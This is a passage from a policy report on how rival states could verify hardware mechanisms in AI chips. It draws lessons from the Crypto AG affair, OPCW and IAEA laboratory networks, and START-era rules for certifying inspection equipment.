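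Such a centre would also need legal protection. American export controls cover the technology for designing advanced chips, so Nvidia would probably need a licence before it could show Chinese reviewers anything useful. A treaty would have to exempt these reviews from both countries' sanctions. Otherwise, either government could use sanctions to end the reviews without breaking its promises about AI.

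## Third-country laboratories and international laboratory networks

Nvidia might never get permission to show its designs to Chinese engineers, whatever a treaty said about sanctions. The United States and China could instead ask a laboratory in a third country to examine the chips, or divide the work among laboratories in several countries.

### What makes an evaluator neutral

An evaluator is neutral between two rivals if neither can reward or punish it much more than the other can. Its neutrality depends on who owns it, who pays it, where it is and who works there. It also depends on whether either rival could close it down with sanctions or export controls, and on how well it can resist intelligence services' attempts to recruit its staff or break into its computers.

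Funding is the easiest of these to arrange. A common fund like the one in Gujarat would work if both states paid into it years in advance, so that neither could cut off the money over an unwelcome verdict. Supplies are harder to secure because a laboratory that takes chips apart needs electron microscopes, spare parts and software, much of which comes from the United States or its allies. American export rules also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export to that person's country, so a Swiss laboratory might need an American licence before a Chinese member of its staff could open Nvidia's files. The United States could probably stop the work of almost any advanced chip laboratory outside China. China can forbid everyone on its territory to deal with a laboratory, as it did with Compliance Testing, but this hurts only a laboratory that does business there.

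Equal ties to China and the United States would not be enough to make a laboratory trustworthy. It could keep quiet about a hidden shutdown command as a favour to Washington, and also tell Beijing how to copy the location key. The first betrayal would harm China and the second would harm the United States, so they would not cancel out.

### Switzerland, Singapore and the multinational testing companies

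Switzerland belongs to no military alliance and has skilled government laboratories. But it adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia in 2022, and Moscow has since said it no longer considers the country neutral. China could reasonably ask what Switzerland would do in a crisis over Taiwan.

Singapore has strong ties to both powers, since it buys American fighter aircraft and China is its largest trading partner. It also issues Common Criteria certificates that other member countries recognise. Computer Weekly's *Singapore can now certify security products based on Common Criteria* reports that the German company T-Systems set up an evaluation laboratory there. That laboratory could evaluate products up to EAL 4, and the company's German laboratories up to EAL 7. An evaluation of a location key against well-equipped attackers might therefore have needed experts from Germany, a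 NATO member.

The United States has not always treated Switzerland or Singapore as a close partner. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 favoured countries import AI chips almost without limit, but it left out both. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. A government that hesitates to sell a country large numbers of chips may also hesitate to send it the chip designs.

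Multinational testing companies have laboratories in both blocs. Applus+ Laboratories, a Spanish company, has one in Shanghai, which an American accreditor has approved for evaluating the security of IT products. Its customers include TMC, a Chinese chip maker, and Winbond, a Taiwanese one. The Shanghai staff only help customers prepare for the official evaluation, which the company's laboratories in Spain carry out. The certification body inside Spain's intelligence service then issues the certificate. American and British investment funds bought the parent company in 2024. A Chinese official could fairly describe Applus+ as a Western laboratory with an office in Shanghai. American officials might object to the Shanghai laboratory, since the FCC will soon refuse radio tests from any laboratory in China, whoever owns it.

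### How American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG

The best-known warning against relying on a neutral country concerns Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption devices to more than 100 governments. Iran, Argentina and many other customers bought the devices to keep their messages secret from the great powers, and chose Crypto AG partly because Switzerland was neutral.

GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, draws on an internal American history of the intelligence operation involving Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices. From the 1950s, American intelligence agencies used the company with its Swedish owner's consent. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it. The company then sold some customers "strong" devices and others "weak" ones, whose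 encryption the agencies could break with a realistic amount of effort. The Germans left at the end of 1993 and the Americans continued alone. The company broke up in 2018, and journalists revealed the full story in February 2020.

Swiss officials had several chances to discover this much earlier. In 1977 the company's former head of research and development told the federal police that German and American intelligence owned it and had it weaken devices meant for export. The army's signals office suggested obtaining a suspect device from abroad, but did not get one until 1982. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove the accusation nor conclusively refute it. Its experts had found that the device's circuits did not match the description in the user manual, which might have meant manipulation or just a bad manual.

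The police opened a new investigation after Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. The company dismissed him soon after his return in 1993, and he took his suspicions to the press. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other people who had worked for the company or sat on its boards. Only two could describe any manipulation of devices, and the rest had heard rumours at most. The police traced the ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein backed by West German money, but closed the case in 1995 without learning who owned the company.

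Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto AG, but it told the police it had no evidence of this. It wanted to read the weakly encrypted messages itself, and later obtained the technical details with American consent. According to Swissinfo, it could read the messages from 2002. The head of the service and one or two colleagues kept the secret, and no defence minister learned of it until 2019. When aides offered the service's director a written note about it in 2017, he refused to take it.

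The committee concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what the company had done. It also found that Swiss law still allowed the country's intelligence service to work with a foreign one in using a Swiss company to spy on other states. In its reply, *Fall Crypto AG* (Bundesrat, 2021), the Swiss government agreed that the service should have told its political superiors. It denied any breach of the 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality and argued that the affair had not damaged Switzerland's credibility, since hardly any foreign government had complained. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because a government can stop trusting Swiss products without saying so. Swissinfo quotes the lawyer Oliver Diggelmann, who considers the affair a clear violation of neutrality, and the political scientist Laurent Goetschel, who thinks the question of neutrality arises only if the authorities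 knew. The inquiry found that the intelligence service knew but its ministers did not.

### What Crypto AG implies for laboratories

Crypto AG was a vendor, so its owners could weaken the product itself, and no independent laboratory checked it for most customers. A laboratory's secret owner could not add a backdoor to an Nvidia chip, but could have the laboratory approve a chip that had one and pass on whatever its staff learned about the location key. The case is therefore a warning about three ways a rival might try to satisfy itself that a laboratory is neutral, though it is not evidence that Swiss laboratories falsify results.

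One safeguard is to check who owns the laboratory, but an owner can stay hidden. The Swiss police failed to identify Crypto AG's owner, even though they could summon witnesses and had the justice ministry's support. A rule like the FCC's, which bars laboratories with hostile owners, works only against owners who disclose their ownership.

A verifying state could also ask the host country's government for a guarantee, but ministers may not know what their own intelligence officials are doing. If a foreign government had asked the Swiss defence minister in 2005 whether the CIA controlled Crypto AG, he could have honestly said that he had no evidence of it. A treaty could require Switzerland to outlaw joint intelligence operations in laboratories that examine AI chips, but the officials who would have had to obey such a law kept the Crypto AG operation secret from their ministers from 1993 to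 2019.

Honest staff may not be enough to make a laboratory trustworthy. Most of Crypto AG's employees were apparently honest and did not know who really owned the company. A laboratory's owner, too, might need the help of only a few people to distort its findings, such as the manager who edits the final report. This is one reason to let the examiners send their raw images and measurements directly to both governments.

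The case also supports the argument for checking products oneself. Crypto AG never sold weak devices to the Swiss authorities, and the committee thought it important that Swiss experts could inspect the devices and influence their design. It recommended buying encryption only from suppliers in Switzerland. This advice relies too much on location, because another Swiss company had sold the government insecure devices. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* identifies it as Omnisec, citing the broadcaster SRF, and adds that the Swiss intelligence services were among the buyers. The defence ministry fixed the weakness once it learned of it. The committee observed that the ability to check devices cannot be separated from the ability to exploit their weaknesses, so a country with competent evaluators probably also has competent codebreakers.

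According to the *Washington Post*, China and the Soviet Union never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had Western ties. China is unlikely to be more trusting now that this suspicion has proved correct.

### How the OPCW uses laboratories from rival states

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning those weapons, uses a network of laboratories run by its member states, many of them rivals, rather than looking for neutral ones. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including India and Pakistan. The United States, Russia and China have two each, and Iran has one. Most of the laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries. One of the Russian laboratories is part of an institute that the European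 Union sanctioned in 2020 and that reportedly developed the Novichok nerve agents.

A laboratory needs accreditation and must take a proficiency test every year. The OPCW adds certain chemicals to samples and sends them to the laboratories, which have to identify the chemicals. They have 15 days, according to a presentation by Havva Atas. To be designated, a laboratory must have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. The OPCW can suspend a laboratory that does badly, and four of the 29 were under suspension in March 2026.

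Laboratories from member states help run these tests. In a 2024 test, Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down prepared the samples and a Brazilian army laboratory evaluated the results (OPCW, 2025). Both Russian laboratories got an A. Although Britain had accused Russia of a nerve agent attack on British soil six years earlier, both sides accepted a British laboratory setting a test for Russian chemists.

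Good results in an announced test show that a laboratory is competent, but the laboratory could still lie about a real case, so the OPCW takes other precautions. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB*, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, analyse two on site and keep five in case outside laboratories need them. At least two laboratories then analyse the sample independently. The inspected state can test its own portion and challenge a result it believes to be false.

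The OPCW also sends control samples, whose contents it knows, along with the real ones, and does not tell the laboratories which are which. A laboratory that invents its results or works carelessly will probably get a control wrong. Controls are less effective against a laboratory that wants to hide one specific finding. If its government had ordered it to overlook one nerve agent, for example, it could report everything else correctly, including the controls, and only another laboratory's result would expose the omission.

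The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* states that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories worked on a case. This secrecy makes it harder for a government to bribe or threaten them, but it also caused problems in the organisation's most controversial investigation.

### The Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain said Russia had used a Novichok agent, but Russia denied this. The OPCW collected its own samples and sent them to four designated laboratories. On 12 April it reported that their results confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

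Two days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had obtained confidential information from Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute on the OPCW's list. According to RFE/RL, he cited a report dated 27 March. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he said that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent, and its chemical precursor. He added that BZ had been in American and British arsenals and that the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it.

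OPCW Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü replied on 18 April, in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), that the organisation's own laboratory had put the BZ precursor in a control sample. Two of the designated laboratories had found it there and reported it, as they should have. He said that it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, and that the laboratories had identified no chemical other than the one in the OPCW's report.

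Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes the Spiez laboratory's spokesman as saying that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying Lavrov's account. The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) reports that Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical.

The control showed that the laboratories could find a chemical nobody had told them to expect. But anyone with a leaked report could present that chemical as a finding from the samples under investigation, and the public had only the OPCW's word that the precursor came from a control. To avoid this in future, the OPCW could write down which samples are controls and what they contain, add a long random number, and publish a cryptographic hash of the text before sending the samples out. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from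 a text, but nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same code. In a dispute, the OPCW could release the text so that everyone could check that it had not invented the control afterwards. A body that tested AI chips could do the same at almost no cost.

Lavrov cited a Swiss laboratory, evidently expecting an international audience to believe it. This was two years before the revelations about Crypto AG, but it suggests that a laboratory can have a reputation that even a hostile government wants to use. Russia did not show the same respect for that laboratory's network when the results went against Russia.

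### The nuclear agency's network

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, does more of the analysis itself. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloths, which pick up particles too small to see. The proportions of uranium isotopes in these particles can show whether a plant has enriched uranium beyond what it declared. The agency has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and shares the work with a network of laboratories in member states, including the United States, Russia and China. It labels the cloths with code numbers so the outside laboratories do not know which plant each cloth came from.

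Having its own laboratories makes the agency less dependent on any one government, although governments still supply its money and staff. A similar laboratory for chips would be harder to staff than to fund. Modernising the Seibersdorf laboratories cost only about €80 million, but a chip laboratory would need people who have examined the newest processors, and most of them work for chip companies or intelligence agencies.

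A correct laboratory analysis can leave important questions unanswered. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said that they had come with second-hand equipment from abroad. One could dispute this explanation without doubting the laboratories' findings. The agency made progress only in 2005, when Pakistan let it examine similar equipment and the results largely supported Iran's account. Similarly, if a laboratory found an undeclared circuit in a chip, the parties would still have to find out who had put it there and why.

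### How chips differ from chemical samples

Chemists know what readings a nerve agent produces, can compare a sample with a reference, and confirm a result by several methods. Examiners who compare a chip with a trusted layout also have a reference, but those looking for a backdoor in the design itself do not.

Dividing the sample is also more difficult, because eight chips from one delivery may differ, while eight portions of a well-mixed liquid are practically the same. A laboratory also destroys the chips it examines, so another laboratory cannot repeat the examination on the same chips. If one laboratory finds an altered chip and another does not, both may be right. Laboratories would have to keep the remains of the chips and exchange their images of them.

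Proficiency tests for chips could be cheap, because a treaty body could alter layout files instead of chips, as Puschner's team did. It could also mix the altered files into real cases as blind controls, so the laboratory would not know which mismatches were planted. This would test only how well a laboratory matches chips to layouts. To test how well it finds a designer's backdoor, someone would have to invent realistic backdoors and keep them secret.

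Confidentiality is the biggest difference between chemical and chip laboratories. A chemical sample rarely contains a trade secret, and identifying a poison does not help the laboratory defeat future inspections. A chip laboratory, however, may need valuable designs and may learn how to copy the location key. Adding laboratories can make the verdict more reliable, but it also increases the risk of a leak. If each laboratory independently has a 10% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 19% with two laboratories and 27% with three.

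### Voting on a verdict

The gain in reliability depends on how the parties combine the laboratories' answers. Suppose the laboratories make independent errors, each passing 20% of bad chips and rejecting 5% of good ones.

If two laboratories examine the chip and both must pass it, a bad chip gets through with probability 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 4%. But either laboratory can now reject a good chip by mistake, so this happens with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>, or 9.75%. With three laboratories and a majority vote, a bad chip gets through if at least two of them pass it:

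3 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 10.4%.

The same formula with 5% in place of 20% gives a 0.725% chance that a majority rejects a good chip. Majority voting therefore suits parties who mainly want to avoid false alarms, while unanimity suits those who mainly want to avoid accepting a bad chip.

These figures assume that every laboratory is honest. The table also shows what happens if one of them always passes or always rejects, whatever it finds.

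| Rule | Bad chips passed | Good chips rejected | Bad chips passed if one laboratory always passes | Good chips rejected if one laboratory always rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 20% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, both must pass | 4% | 9.75% | 20% | 100% |
| Three, two must pass | 10.4% | 0.725% | 36% | 9.75% |
| Three, all must pass | 0.8% | 14.3% | 4% | 100% |

If one of three laboratories passes every chip, a bad chip can win a majority vote by fooling at least one of the other two. The chance of this is 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>, or 36%, compared with 20% for a single honest laboratory. Requiring a unanimous vote lowers the chance to 4%, but it lets any laboratory block every chip. China could use such a veto to keep out American chips for commercial reasons, and the United States could do the same to Chinese ones.

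If the rivals compromised on a panel of one American, one Chinese and one third-country laboratory, deciding by majority, they could still depend on finding a neutral evaluator. If the American laboratory always passed American chips and the Chinese one always rejected them, their votes would cancel out. The third laboratory would then decide every case alone, with its original error rates of 20% and 5%, even though the rivals had paid for three evaluations. Both governments would also have strong reason to put pressure on it.

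### Shared blind spots

As with Infineon's chips, laboratories that use the same methods can all miss the same flaw. Suppose each laboratory still passes 20% of bad chips, but half of these have a flaw that no laboratory can see. Then 10% of bad chips pass under any rule. For the remaining 90%, each laboratory must miss the flaw one time in nine to keep its total at 20%. If two laboratories must both pass the chip, the chance that a bad one gets through is

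0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)<sup>2</sup> = 11.1%,

nearly three times the 4% under independence. With a majority of three it is 13.1%. Even if three laboratories must all agree, it is 10.1%, compared with 0.8% before. If they shared all their blind spots, three laboratories would be no better than one.

The OPCW's tests offer a real example of a shared weakness. OPCW (2026), published in March, gives the results of the 58th test, in which 25 regular participants had to identify seven chemicals. Nine fell short on N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, while no more than four fell short on any other chemical. Two participants picked at random would both have fallen short on that compound about 12% of the time, compared with an average of about 3% across all seven chemicals. Someone who wanted to deceive the laboratories would choose the difficult compound, so the average makes them look less vulnerable to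 deception than they are. However, the OPCW's designated laboratories did better than the other participants, and its rules would keep most of the nine away from real samples.

The parties could reduce shared blind spots by giving laboratories different tasks. One could image the circuits, another could try to extract the key from a working chip, and a third could analyse the design mathematically. This would probably help more than sending the same chip to three laboratories that follow the same manual. Voting would be less suitable, though, because a laboratory that had only tried to extract the key would have no basis for outvoting one that had found a suspicious circuit.

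### Rejections that need evidence

The same OPCW test suggests a better rule than counting votes. All nine participants had reported the difficult compound, but they got no credit because they had not supplied enough data to prove it. A chip authority could likewise ignore any rejection that lacks evidence other laboratories can reproduce, and let a single rejection that has such evidence block a chip.

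With three honest laboratories whose errors are independent, a bad chip would have a 0.8% chance of getting through, because all three would have to miss the flaw. If one laboratory always passed chips, the chance would rise to 4%. A laboratory that always rejected them would have the same effect, since the authority would ignore its unsupported verdicts, but it could no longer block good chips. Laboratories would still reject some good chips by mistake, though the others should catch most of these errors when they tried to reproduce the finding. Under this rule, a rival laboratory's eagerness to find faults would also help catch bad chips.

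The rule could demand too much proof against suspicious designs. When Shumow and Ferguson warned in 2007 that the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG might contain a backdoor, they could show how it would work but not that anyone held the secret number. A chip authority that demanded complete proof would have passed the generator. The authority should therefore also let a laboratory object to any unexplained design choice that could hide a backdoor, and require the designer to justify or change it.

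## What arms control agreements require of inspection equipment and its certifiers

When the United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988, inspectors brought measuring equipment into the rival's bases and factories. Each government examined the other's equipment itself instead of looking for a neutral laboratory to do it. Later treaties refined this arrangement, and scientists have since tried to extend it to instruments that measure nuclear warheads, whose designs are secret.

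### Host certification and authentication

Arms control specialists distinguish two examinations of inspection equipment, certification and authentication. *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols* (Marleau, 2015) defined them for a meeting of American and Chinese experts in Beijing. Certification is how the host becomes confident that its sensitive information stays secure, and authentication is how the inspecting side becomes confident that the reported result reflects what is really there.

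Host certification (so named to distinguish it from commercial certification) therefore deals with the harmlessness claim, and authentication with the function claim. The match is imperfect because the host of a mechanism inside an AI chip would have to certify more than hosts in arms control have. A radiation detector might reveal how a warhead is built, but it cannot switch the missile off, so hosts have mainly worried about secrets and about safety near explosives and fuel. A mechanism inside an AI chip might be able to shut the chip down.

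Each examination is fairly simple on its own, but the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment. Suppose American inspectors bring a detector to a Russian base. If the Russians examine it and hand it back, the Americans could add a hidden recorder before using it. If the Russians keep it until the inspection, they could alter it to give low readings.

Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, wrote that research on authentication and certification had been going on for 30 years. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) gave guidance for equipment to verify the disassembly and storage of nuclear weapons. The usual advice is to keep equipment simple and modular, open all its source code to inspection, and plan for authentication from the start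 of the design. Modern AI chips are very far from meeting this advice, although a small separate device could follow it.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspection protocol let the host's escorts examine the inspectors' equipment each time it entered the country. Both sides had to be satisfied that the equipment could not perform functions unconnected with the inspection. If an item failed this test, the escorts could impound it until the inspectors left. This rule closely resembles the harmlessness claim, and it is much easier to apply to simple tools such as tape measures than to computers.

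American inspectors also kept a permanent watch on the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. The factory was associated with two missiles, the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to tell the two missiles apart. It measured the length and diameter of a missile's second stage while the missile was inside its railway car.

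In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum authorising the monitoring equipment and procedures, according to the same history on the Federation of American Scientists site. In late February 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised the machine, but the Soviets disagreed, according to the same account. Delegations flew in from Moscow and Washington. Lifflander (2015) reports that an intercontinental missile left the factory during the dispute, and calls its departure a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

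The Soviet concern about the tape was reasonable. The inspectors needed only two measurements, but a stored X-ray image might have let American analysts study a permitted missile at leisure. A treaty on AI chips would need to specify, before the first device arrives, what a mechanism records, where it stores the record and who may copy it. It should also settle what the host may do during a dispute, because a data centre would still have models to train, just as the Votkinsk factory had missiles to deliver.

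### Detectors under START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, and New START, in force from 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspectors sometimes had to establish that an object was not nuclear, and they used neutron detectors because plutonium gives off neutrons.

Under START, the verifying state supplied the radiation detector (U.S. Department of State, *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*). New START also allowed the host state to supply it if a joint commission of the two governments agreed (*Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*).

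| | START | New START, verifying state's detector | New START, host state's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample for the other side | One of each model, to buy or examine | One of each model, to buy or examine | One of each model, with documents on how it works |
| Time to accept or refuse it | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Sets in storage at each point of entry | One to three | One to three | One to three |
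| Time to examine those sets | 5 days | 8 hours | As the parties agree |
| Protection in storage | Verifying state's tamper-proof containers | Verifying state's tamper-proof containers | Host state's containers under the verifying state's seals |
| Who picks the set for an inspection | Inspectors | Inspectors | Inspectors |
| If every container shows tampering | Inspectors use a spare set they brought | Inspectors use a spare set they brought | Inspectors may examine the sets again, for up to 12 hours |

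Whichever side supplied the detectors, the other side's experts examined a sample and then the sets meant for actual use, because the supplier chose the sample and could have sent a clean one. The experts could partly disassemble the sets in the owner's presence, as long as they damaged nothing, and the owner could then check that the detectors still worked. A state that bought its sample could presumably take it apart completely, but the second examination was much less invasive and might have missed a small change inside a chip.

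Under these rules, Russia accepted detectors from Sandia National Laboratories, which also engineers American nuclear weapons. New START's list of American equipment includes a neutron detector that Sandia built specially, and *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) reports that American inspectors had recently used a newer Sandia model in Russia for the first time. Under an ownership rule like the FCC's, Russia would have refused Sandia's detectors outright. Because the treaty let Russian experts open them, Russia did not need to trust Sandia as much.

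The measurement was simple enough for both sides to follow. The host's escort operated the detector while the inspectors watched and chose where to point it. The escort first took two background readings at a distance from the object, and averaged them. If the average was *B* counts, the object passed as non-nuclear when its own average reading was no higher than

*B* + 4√*B*,

rounded up to a whole number. With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. Radiation counts vary at random, and since each average came from two readings, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about √*B*. An innocent object would therefore exceed the limit only about once in 30,000 tests. New START allowed the detector's electronics to do this calculation, but the host could insist on a check by hand.

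Under START, inspectors tested the host's missile containers as well as their own detector, since a host could have lined a container with material that absorbs neutrons. The escort put a small neutron source inside the container and took readings outside, at up to four points that the inspectors chose, then repeated the readings at the same distances without the container. A large difference would show that the container was blocking radiation. The equivalent for AI chips would be to check that nobody had shielded or bypassed a mechanism, which examining the mechanism alone cannot show.

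The detectors stayed simple largely because they did not measure secrets. Under New START, inspectors used them only on objects that the host had declared non-nuclear, and the host could put up shields to keep neutrons from nearby warheads out of the detector. The host could also cover the warheads while inspectors counted them. Because the detector measured nothing secret, the host could tolerate a display that showed every neutron count. A mechanism on an AI chip would often operate beside model weights and customers' data, where full readings would be much harder to allow.

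### Satellite receivers that the host supplied

New START also has a close parallel to checking a chip's location. Inspectors had to confirm that they were at the missile silo they had chosen. The host supplied the satellite receivers they used and chose the navigation system. American inspectors in Russia could therefore be using a Russian receiver that relied on GLONASS, Russia's own satellite navigation system.

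The inspectors tested each receiver at two agreed reference points near the airport, one chosen by the escort and one by an inspector. The receiver's reading had to be within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receiver in a container, which the escort kept until they reached the silo and the inspectors checked the seal.

A receiver could have passed this test and still given a false position at the silo, because Russia knew all the reference points and could have programmed it to be accurate only there. The treaty banned interference with the navigation signals, but the ban depended on Russia's compliance, and the treaty required only that a broken seal be recorded in the inspection report. This was tolerable because a false reading would have gained Russia little. American satellites had photographed the silos for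 decades, and the inspectors could look around. An official checking a chip from thousands of kilometres away would have far less other evidence, and would need a stronger test than a few correct results from known places.

### Seals, people and disputes

Shipping gives either side a chance to tamper with equipment, as the NSA did with the Cisco router. START therefore required both sides' seals on packed cargo containing equipment for permanently monitored factories. An inspector and an escort examined the seals together on arrival, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol*. The department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists devices to authenticate data, cables and gate seals among the equipment that could be used at the factory gates. New START allowed nobody into a store of the other side's equipment unless representatives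 of both sides were present.

The treaties also protected inspectors. The *START Treaty Inspection Protocol* gave them the same inviolability as diplomats, so the host could not arrest them. In return, the host could have an inspector recalled, for example for breaking the inspection rules. Hans Bühler, the Crypto AG salesman whom Iran held for nine months, had no such protection, and neither would an engineer from a commercial laboratory who found something embarrassing in a Chinese data centre.

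When equipment failed, inspectors usually had to record the failure and continue. New START required this if none of the host's detectors worked although their containers were intact. The host then had to explain the possible cause and what it had done to prevent a recurrence. Inspectors also reported any object that exceeded the radiation limit. Disagreements could go to the joint commission, which could not outvote either government.

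This kept small faults from ruining an inspection, and no single reading mattered much, but it also gave a cheating host an easy excuse. The rules would suit AI chips only if they limited how often a host could claim a malfunction. For instance, a third failure within a year could give the verifying state the right to take the broken device away and install its own.

*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and that the United States never formally answered a Russian offer to keep observing its main limits. Both countries had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia suspended American inspections of its sites. According to SpaceWar, Moscow blamed American obstacles to Russian inspections in the United States, and no inspections took place afterwards. Neither side blamed a detector.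 The equipment rules seem to have worked adequately until the governments fell out over other things, a dispute that no rule about seals could have prevented.

China was never a party to any of these treaties, so American and Chinese officials have little experience of examining each other's inspection equipment. On 19 November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. An AI treaty might therefore be the first time American and Chinese officials try to examine each other's equipment.

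### Random selection of duplicates

START's two examinations did not fully solve the problem of who handles the equipment last. American weapons scientists have developed a procedure that comes closer, using several identical devices:

1. The two states design the device together and have a number of identical units built.
2. The host examines the units and certifies them. It can take some apart completely, as long as enough remain.
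3. The inspectors choose one unit at random for the measurement and one or more others to take home. Until they choose, the host does not know which unit will have which fate.
4. Both sides seal the unit for the measurement and keep it in view until they use it.
5. The host keeps the used unit, which may have recorded secrets. The inspectors' own laboratory takes the others apart and compares them with the agreed design.

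The host has the last access to every unit, so it can be confident that the inspectors have not added a recorder. The inspectors can never examine the unit they used, but they learn about it from its duplicates. If the inspectors had the last access instead, the roles would reverse and the host would make the random choice.

If inspectors use one of four units and take another home, a host that has altered one unit has a 25% chance that they will use it and the same chance that they will take it home and discover the change. If the host alters two, the chance that the inspectors use an altered unit and take home a good one rises to 33%, but the chance of discovery rises to 50%. The risk of being caught grows with repeated inspections, and a host that alters one unit in four before each of ten inspections has only about a 6% chance of never being caught.

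As with the sampling of chips, these odds assume that the laboratory recognises an alteration when it sees one. The procedure also misses changes that the host makes after the draw, which is why the fourth step matters. It does not show whether the host has put the right object in front of the device, or whether a hidden transmitter nearby is sending the device false signals. The choice must also be random, and dice that both sides can inspect are safer than a computer program that one of them wrote.

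START and New START included most of the steps needed for destructive examination of randomly chosen equipment, but in separate procedures. One side received a sample to take apart, and inspectors chose among up to three stored detector sets after the host had examined them. But the supplier picked the sample, and the detector rules did not provide for sending a randomly chosen set away for destructive examination after the host had had access to it.

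AI chips suit the procedure because factories make thousands of identical copies. They suit it less well because a chip's location key has to stay secret for years in its owner's hands, whereas an arms inspector uses a detector for a few hours. Examining unused duplicates can show what the factory delivered, but only examining used chips, which the procedure leaves with the host, can show what the owner did to them later. The two states could examine some used chips together inside the host state, after erasing any memory that might hold model weights, but this would give the host more opportunity to interfere.

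### Information barriers

An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead has to measure something secret. An information barrier is a set of electronics and procedures that takes the full measurement but shows the inspector only a yes or no.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system in the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996. They wanted the agency to verify that plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons did not return to military use. Some of this material would still be in the shape of weapon parts, and the agency's inspectors come from many countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. If inspectors had seen the raw measurements, they could have learned about weapon design.

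The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built the most complete prototype, known as AVNG, with American support. It measured neutrons and gamma rays to determine whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. A computer inside the barrier compared each result with its threshold and lit a lamp, and the inspectors saw only the lamps.

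AVNG also had an open mode, which displayed its full measurements of unclassified plutonium samples so that inspectors could check that the instruments worked. But a rigged device could measure correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode. Inspectors would learn more by testing it in secure mode with samples they knew should pass or fail, and by sending duplicate devices to their own laboratory.

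The partners drafted a model agreement before the Initiative ended in 2002, but neither Russia nor the United States signed it. The Russian laboratory demonstrated AVNG to American visitors in 2009, but the IAEA has never used it to inspect real weapon parts. The partners had shown that a yes-or-no system could be built, but had not settled how the IAEA would authenticate equipment that the host had built and kept.

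Britain and Norway approached the same problem by designing the equipment together, in a joint initiative that began in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state and British experts played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. They followed a mock weapon through its dismantlement, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. Their information barrier had a detector, simple electronics, and a red and a green light. They later worked on a version that would recognise weapons-grade plutonium.

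Because Britain and Norway designed the device together, both knew what it was supposed to contain. But joint design could not show what a particular unit contained after the host had stored it, so authentication remained a problem. A green light also could not prove that the object was a real warhead, since a host might substitute other plutonium with the right properties. The exercise is only modest evidence about rivals, because Britain and Norway are close allies and neither had much reason to cheat on a mock weapon.

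A barrier is attractive for an AI treaty because it limits how much a hidden channel can leak. A device that gave one yes or no every hour could leak at most 8,760 bits a year, or about 1.1 kilobytes, unless it also had a secret transmitter or varied the timing of its answers. That is far less than the 280 kilobytes a year that a chip could hide in hourly replies of 256 bits, but still enough for a few encryption keys.

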